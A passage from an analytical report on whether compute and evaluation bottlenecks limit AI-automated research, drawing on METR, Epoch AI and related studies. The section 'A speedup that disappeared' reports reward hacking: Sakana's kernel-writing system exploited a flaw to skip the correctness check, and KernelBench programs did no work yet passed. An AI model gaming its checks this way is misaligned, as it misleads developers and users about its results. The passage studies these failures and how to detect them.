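The first estimate is based on better data but isn't very stable. It drops to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently. Even 0.89 would imply a weak bottleneck, with a limit of about 325 at equal weights.

The data cover too few companies and years to give a firm answer, even with better statistics. DeepMind supplies 11 of the 27 observations. The main trends also moved together, with chips getting cheaper as models got larger, so it is hard to tell what caused companies to buy more compute. The staff counts include people who don't do research, and many of the wage figures come from job postings and similar sources. A research breakthrough could also raise both wages and spending on compute, which would look like a response to prices.

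The data also come from a period when compute per researcher was rising enormously. Additional compute evidently remained useful, which is some evidence against strong complementarity between labor and raw compute. But automated research would lower the ratio of compute to labor, because labor would grow much faster than compute, and the elasticity may be different at lower ratios. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

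### Improvements that need large models

The argument about training compute has more direct experimental support. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern features from a small Transformer and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most features made less than a twofold difference. All the tested improvements together, including the switch from the older LSTM design, made training 7.9 times as efficient, compared with 21.7 times if the separate gains are multiplied. Even after allowing for untested improvements, Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than a hundredfold gain in small models.

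Most of the rest seems to depend on scale, because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with training compute. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate these gains:

| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early Transformer | 352 times |
| A better balance between model size and training data | 3.7 times |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 times |
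| Total | about 3,360 times |

The first two changes depend on scale and account for 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. Epoch AI's figure of over 20,000, cited above, came from an earlier version of this study and a larger training run.

Gains of this kind can grow without any new discoveries. With training budgets growing about fourfold a year, the advantage of a current Transformer over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year. This growth would stop if budgets stopped growing. When the same series of models is compared with an earlier Transformer instead, efficiency doubles initially and then doesn't improve.

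Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A from 10 to 20 leaves it at 100 unless T also increases. Under this formula, even unlimited research labor couldn't keep improving a model trained with a fixed amount of compute.

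Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, where they derive that METR's time horizon grows in proportion to compute. However, their model rules out self-sustaining software progress by assumption. Their data also come from 2019 to 2025, when compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates, so the data can't separate the effect of compute from that of anything else that grew steadily.

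How much this matters for automated research depends on what AI discovers next. A laboratory that already trains very large models would get the full benefit of a new scale-dependent method immediately, without increasing its budget. It would miss only the growth in benefit from old discoveries. Forethought accounts for that loss by reducing its estimate of r from 3 to 1.7, which leads to a final estimate of 1.2. A reduction to 1.4 would have led to a final estimate of 1.

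Companies may also have found scale-dependent improvements because they were scaling up. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company has little reason to look for methods that require a much larger budget than it expects to have. By the same reasoning, a laboratory with a fixed budget would look harder for methods that help at its current scale, though nobody knows how many of these exist.

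The evidence for scale dependence is also limited because Gundlach and colleagues tested models with at most 29 million parameters. Better tuning of the LSTM could change the result, although the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain when the measured difference in scaling varies by 25%. The study stops in 2023 and leaves out reasoning training and experiments on data quality. Epoch AI noted in early 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

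### Getting more from each experiment

A laboratory short of compute can try to learn more from the compute it has. If its researchers learn twice as much per hour of computing, this has the same effect as doubling its experiment compute, and the limit on research effort doubles.

Choosing experiments better can raise the limit that compute places on research progress. Claude Opus 5.5's 2.3-fold advantage in TasteVal would raise the limit by the same factor if it applied to all of a laboratory's research. A lasting acceleration would require the advantage to keep growing.

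Researchers can also run smaller tests, and Whitfill and Wu include a factor for this in their model. If tests at a thousandth of full size are just as informative, a laboratory can run 1,000 times as many on the same machines. A constant factor doesn't change the elasticity, but if AI became better at predicting large-scale results from small tests, the factor would rise and offset a shortage of machines.

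Small tests have misled the whole field before. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI published rules for dividing a training budget between a larger model and more data. Later work found that the rules recommended too little data, partly because the experiments behind them were too small. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that correcting this made training 3.7 times as efficient at the scale of 2023. A method might also make small models worse and large ones better, and researchers who ran only small tests would discard it. Epoch AI also quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

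More efficient code lets researchers run more experiments on the same machines. After the improvements to the NanoGPT speedrun, for example, a laboratory could run that experiment about 30 times as often. But code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. If a laboratory uses its efficiency gains to train larger models, each full-size experiment also takes as much computing as before. It could avoid this by keeping its models the same size for a while, at the risk of falling behind a competitor that trains larger ones.

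Running AI researchers also takes compute. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have been at most 1% before, so it could grow without taking much from experiments. Another 100-fold increase would be impossible. As the share grows, a laboratory with fixed compute has to give up experiments to run more AI researchers, unless the models come to need less compute.

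### What the doubled pace at Anthropic rules out

If extra labor were useless without extra compute, Anthropic's progress would have been hard to speed up. As calculated earlier, METR's estimates imply that AI made software improve about 2.1 times as fast as before. Suppose experiment compute stayed on its old trend, labor and compute have equal weights, and the pace of improvement is proportional to research effort. Then more labor alone could produce a 2.1-fold speedup only if the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute were above about 0.52.

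That rules out the strongest claims about a compute bottleneck but leaves very different futures open:

| Elasticity | Labor needed for a 2.1-fold gain | Limit with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 9.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 0.8 | 5.2 times | 16 times |
| 1 | 4.4 times | no limit |

Estimates of researcher uplift at Anthropic range from about 2 to 10, which is too wide to tell these rows apart. Anthropic has already had most of the speedup it can get from labor if the elasticity is 0.6, but most of that speedup is still to come if the elasticity is 0.8.

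The calculation also assumes that experiment compute stayed on its old trend, but METR ruled out faster growth only in training compute. Tadepalli thinks experiment compute probably grew to match the extra labor. One Anthropic researcher described being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". In Tadepalli's main calculation, AI accounts for 44% of the acceleration and extra experiment compute for 36%, with 20% unexplained.

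This assumes that extra experiment compute costs the same however much Anthropic uses. If Anthropic had to take machines from training or paying customers, it would have added fewer. Tadepalli finds that AI's share would reach METR's 80% only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling of compute. METR's public evidence can't settle this. If experiment compute did keep pace with labor, the doubled pace would not rule out any elasticity, even 0, because doubling both inputs doubles research effort whatever the elasticity is.

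METR expects no significant shortage of experiment compute over the next year. Anthropic has been able to keep buying more compute so far. According to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The total doesn't show how much went to experiments.

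That growth will be hard to sustain. Epoch AI explains that Anthropic and OpenAI have expanded faster than the world's supply of AI compute because they still use a fairly small share of it. Within a few years that share may be much larger, and their growth would then depend more on how quickly the world makes chips. Speeding up chip production would require dramatic economic changes, because annual investment in AI is already approaching $1 trillion. Compute could therefore become an important limit just as AI labor becomes most abundant, even if it isn't one in 2026.

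Cunningham and colleagues suggest tracking how much each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research effort, which could reveal a compute limit as it approached. In their model, progress could keep accelerating without more compute if each point raised research effort by at least 15%. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Even if AI had made Anthropic's engineers four times as productive over that range, the gain would be only about 9% per point. They think the percentage has been rising. If it started to fall while models kept improving, a shortage of compute would be one likely reason.

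### Data that would settle the question

The most direct test would be to give similar teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and experiment compute, as Ho and Whitfill propose for compute alone. The amounts would have to be very unequal, because small changes give similar results at quite different elasticities. With equal weights, research effort would rise as follows:

| Elasticity | Twice the labor | 4 times the labor | 100 times the labor |
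|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 2.0 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 2.3 | 30 |

Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labor for the experiment because a company could run 100 times as many AI agents but could not hire 100 times as many people. The agents would need a fixed allowance of experiment compute, with the cost of running them counted separately. Some of the teams should also work at close to full scale. Otherwise the experiment could show that labor replaces compute in small tests but miss a bottleneck in large ones.

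Cunningham and colleagues also propose a much cheaper survey, which would ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would help establish the weights but would be of little use for estimating the elasticity, because the first column of the table ranges only from 1.33 to 1.46, and people's estimates of AI's effect on their own work have been wrong by far more than that.

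Companies could also publish how they already use their compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes regular reports on how the company allocates compute. To test Tadepalli's argument, the reports would have to separate compute used for experiments from compute used for final training runs and for running AI researchers, and include data from before October 2025. If experiment compute per unit of labor fell sharply while software kept improving at the faster pace, that would be good evidence against a strong bottleneck. If experiment compute and labor grew together, outsiders would still need an experiment to find out whether labor alone could have produced the gains.

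## Testing whether evaluation is the limit

A laboratory with plenty of researchers and compute still has to determine which of its ideas are good. AI has made its clearest gains on kernels, training scripts and arithmetic circuits, where a computer can score every attempt.

A score helps a model during both training and use. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, which needs a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. A trained model can also use a score to pick the best of many attempts or learn which changes helped. In TasteVal, models seemed to use compute less efficiently when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score.

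Evaluation poses three separate problems. Getting a score can take a long time, the score can be wrong, and when no score exists, someone has to judge the result.

### Waiting for a score

Suppose a researcher spends an hour thinking of each change, tests it, and uses the result to choose the next one. AI cuts the thinking to a minute. If the test also takes a minute, each round shrinks from 61 minutes to 2, and the research goes about 30 times as fast. If the test takes nine hours, each round shrinks from 10 hours to just over 9, and the research goes 1.1 times as fast.

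Running several tests at once shortens the wait, but the researcher needs more machines and has to choose all the tests before seeing any results. In machine learning, the wait for a score is therefore mostly due to limited compute, and counting evaluation and compute as separate bottlenecks would exaggerate the limits on progress. Chip designers have a separate problem, because the final test of a chip requires months of manufacturing.

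People often replace a slow test with a quick approximation, which saves time but adds error. AlphaChip's proxy cost, for example, was almost useless for telling which of several decent layouts had the best timing.

### Searching with a faulty test

Suppose 1 in 100 of the candidates an AI system generates is good. A test passes all the good ones, but also 2% of the bad ones. Out of 10,000 candidates, it passes 100 good ones and 198 bad ones, so only about a third of those that pass are good. In general, if g is the share of candidates that are good and e is the share of bad ones that pass,

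share of passed candidates that are good = g / (g + (1 − g) × e)

A better test or a better generator raises the share, but generating more candidates doesn't, because the number of candidates doesn't appear in this formula.

| | Good candidates passed | Bad candidates passed | Share of passed candidates that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 candidates | 100 | 198 | 34% |
| 100,000 candidates | 1,000 | 1,980 | 34% |
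| 10,000 candidates, but the test passes only 0.2% of bad ones | 100 | 20 | 83% |
| 10,000 candidates, but 1 in 10 is good | 1,000 | 180 | 85% |

Generating more candidates produces more good ones, but the team still has to find them. If it can thoroughly check 60 candidates a week, it will find about 20 good ones, whether the AI generates 10,000 or 100,000. With the better test, it would find about 50.

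Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that coding benchmarks often reuse tests that programmers wrote for one particular change, and these tests can reject other correct solutions. If the test in the example also rejected half the good candidates, only 20% of those that passed would be good.

The example assumes that bad candidates pass by luck. A system that searches for high scores may also exploit weaknesses in the test, which researchers call reward hacking. If this raised the share of bad candidates that pass from 2% to 20%, fewer than 5% of the candidates that passed would be good.

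### A speedup that disappeared

In February 2025, the startup Sakana AI announced a system that used language models to write kernels for Nvidia's GPUs. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that outside testers couldn't verify the claimed speedups over ordinary code in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. One user measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*.

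The system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that in some cases let it avoid the check for correct answers. In *Import AI 401*, Clark (2025) describes this as the system marking its own homework, but also finds some of the results impressive. Sakana apologized, strengthened the check and began revising its results, according to a statement reproduced in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*.

False results are especially likely among the highest scores. The hardware limits how fast a correct kernel can run, but a kernel that skips the calculation can appear much faster. A developer who keeps only the fastest kernels will therefore tend to select any that skip it.

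Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes several ways this has happened on a benchmark for AI-written kernels. Some programs contained a new kernel but never used it. Others did no work, and the checker read their answers from previously used memory. The lab has since made its tests more robust and published guidance for judging whether a claimed speedup is plausible.

Another safeguard is to score the code on tasks the agent hasn't seen, as *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* does for kernels and other algorithms. The best check is whether the improvement works in practice. Google's AlphaEvolve kernel passed that check by reducing Gemini's training time.

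### Code that passes its tests but isn't ready to use

A test can also work as intended and still miss much of what people want from a piece of work. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured this for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects. The benchmark runs automated tests on a model's code, whereas in a real project, maintainers decide which changes to accept.

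METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects to review 296 AI-written changes. The changes covered 95 issues and came from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted. METR didn't tell them which changes AI had written. For the main comparison, METR counted any change that failed the automated tests as rejected.

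The maintainers accepted 68% of the human-written changes, or about 32 out of 47, even though their projects had already accepted all of them, so people's judgments are evidently noisy too. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%.

After this adjustment, the models still scored 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than by automated tests (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

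Maintainers rejected some changes because they didn't fix the problem or broke other code. They rejected others that worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards. They accepted only slightly more of Claude Opus 4's changes than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of Opus 4's failures were only about code quality, so the acceptance rate understates its progress.

The models might have done better with more than one attempt, since human programmers usually get comments and revise their work. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The maintainers were also working with old issues and without their usual automated checks, though METR made things easier for the models by telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests.

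The estimated time horizon depends heavily on the standard used. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was about 50 minutes based on automated tests and 8 minutes based on maintainers' judgments. These estimates are rough because few of the benchmark's tasks take people very long. If the ratio between them stayed constant, the doubling time would be the same under both standards, and the only difference would be that models reached each level later under the maintainers' standard.

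METR found weak evidence of a growing gap between scores from automated tests and scores from maintainers. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend either way.

Newer models still have trouble meeting maintainers' standards on hard tasks. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score, only 13.4%, on the hardest part of a benchmark built around those standards. That score isn't comparable with METR's, because the tasks are different and the benchmark's designers chose this part to be difficult.

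### When people have to judge

Many research results have no automated test, so someone has to decide whether they are right and worth pursuing. The best recent survey of this problem, *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), covers scientists in general rather than AI developers. The study, by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK.

The scientists who reported net time savings from AI saved an average of nearly seven hours a week by their own account (Campus Technology, *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs*, 2026). They made up about three quarters of the sample (DeepTech, *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告*, 2026). If the others saved nothing, the average for everyone is about five hours.

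Testing doesn't seem to have kept up with new hypotheses. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 41% of surveyed scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years.

Checking AI output also takes up some of the time saved. Hall reports that 89% of those who saved time spent more than a tenth of it checking, and 46% spent more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours a week, a quarter is 1 hour 45 minutes.

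A growing backlog doesn't necessarily mean that science is slowing down. DeepTech gives the example of a laboratory that used to have 10 ideas a month and test 8 of them, and now has 100 ideas and tests 10. If it picks ideas at random and they are as good as before, it will make only 25% more discoveries. But it could make many more if it can tell which 10 of the 100 are most promising.

We can't tell from the survey which of these is happening, because it didn't measure the quality of the hypotheses, as Codreanu acknowledged to Gamble (2026) in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*. The survey also relies on self-reports, and Hall notes that frequent AI users may be overrepresented because the scientists came from online panels.

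Codreanu is optimistic that AI can help choose what to test, for example by scoring hypotheses on feasibility, novelty and expected value. But as Gamble points out, the hard part is deciding how to weigh these against each other, since an expensive and uncertain hypothesis may be worth much more than one that is easy to test.

If scientists avoid results that are hard to check, AI could also change which questions they study. Nearly half of the scientists surveyed said AI encouraged safer, more incremental projects in their own work. A laboratory might then report faster progress partly because it chose problems where progress is easier to measure.

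The survey probably overstates the problem for software and machine learning. The bottleneck scientists chose most often was physical experiments and data collection, at 24% overall and 30% in the physical sciences and engineering. Computational fields can test without a laboratory, as Codreanu pointed out to Gamble, though they still need compute and good benchmarks.

The effort of checking AI's output is more relevant to software. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, examined over half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when the task required more expertise. These figures don't depend on people's memories, but they exclude checking done outside the chat, and a request for a revision doesn't always mean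 that something was wrong.

### AI as the checker

AI can also review code, write tests and prove theorems, so evaluation may get easier along with the work being evaluated. The case is strongest for formal proofs, because a program such as Lean checks every step against fixed rules and people don't have to trust the AI that wrote the proof. In the formula above, e then falls almost to zero, and a laboratory can search through as many candidates as its resources allow.

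People still have to state correctly what the AI should prove. Suppose a programmer asks for a proof that a sorting program always puts its output in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, so the programmer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Chip designers face the same difficulty.

According to DeepTech, the mathematician Terence Tao has warned that AI could produce proofs faster than mathematicians can understand them. This matters less for a laboratory that wants a faster version of an existing program, since it only needs to know that both versions give the same results. But a laboratory usually can't prove that a new training method will produce a better model, so it still has to run the experiment.

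Automated code review is less reliable than proof but applies more widely. The company that told its engineers to double their output automated much of its review without immediate trouble, but that doesn't show how many faults the automated reviewers found or missed.

How useful an AI reviewer is depends on whether it catches the mistakes that the first test missed. Of the 298 candidates that passed in the example, 198 were bad. If an AI reviewer rejected 90% of the bad candidates and 10% of the good ones, 82% of those remaining would be good. If it rejected only 30% of the bad ones and still 10% of the good ones, 39% would be good. The lower rejection rate is more likely if the reviewer and the author are the same model, because they may overlook the same mistakes.

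Researchers could measure this by putting faults into code that its tests don't catch, then counting how many an AI reviewer finds and how much good code it rejects. The same method would work for chips. Synopsys reports its verification agent's speed and coverage but not how many errors the agent found or missed, so its figures don't answer this question.

How teams use AI reviewers probably also matters. Agarwal and colleagues found that only the person who started the agent examined 40.1% of agents' pull requests; the comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. They also analyzed 3,100 articles and online discussions about code review, and concluded that AI could make software better or worse depending on the reviewers' expertise and how the team organizes its reviews. But these sources mostly contain programmers' opinions, which are more useful for deciding what to test than for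 predicting the results.

Some evidence suggests that AI is improving evaluation itself. OpenAI says better models have made flaws in benchmarks easier to detect. Designing a good test from scratch seems harder than finding flaws in an existing one, judging by METR's November results, though newer models are getting better at it. If that continues, laboratories may soon be able to automate much more of their testing.

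A laboratory could track whether its checking is keeping pace by recording the hours people spend on evaluation for each result that later holds up. At half an hour per candidate, the original test in the example requires about 1.5 hours of human checking for each good result, and the better test requires about 0.6. If AI is relieving the bottleneck, this number should fall without a rise in the share of results that later prove wrong.
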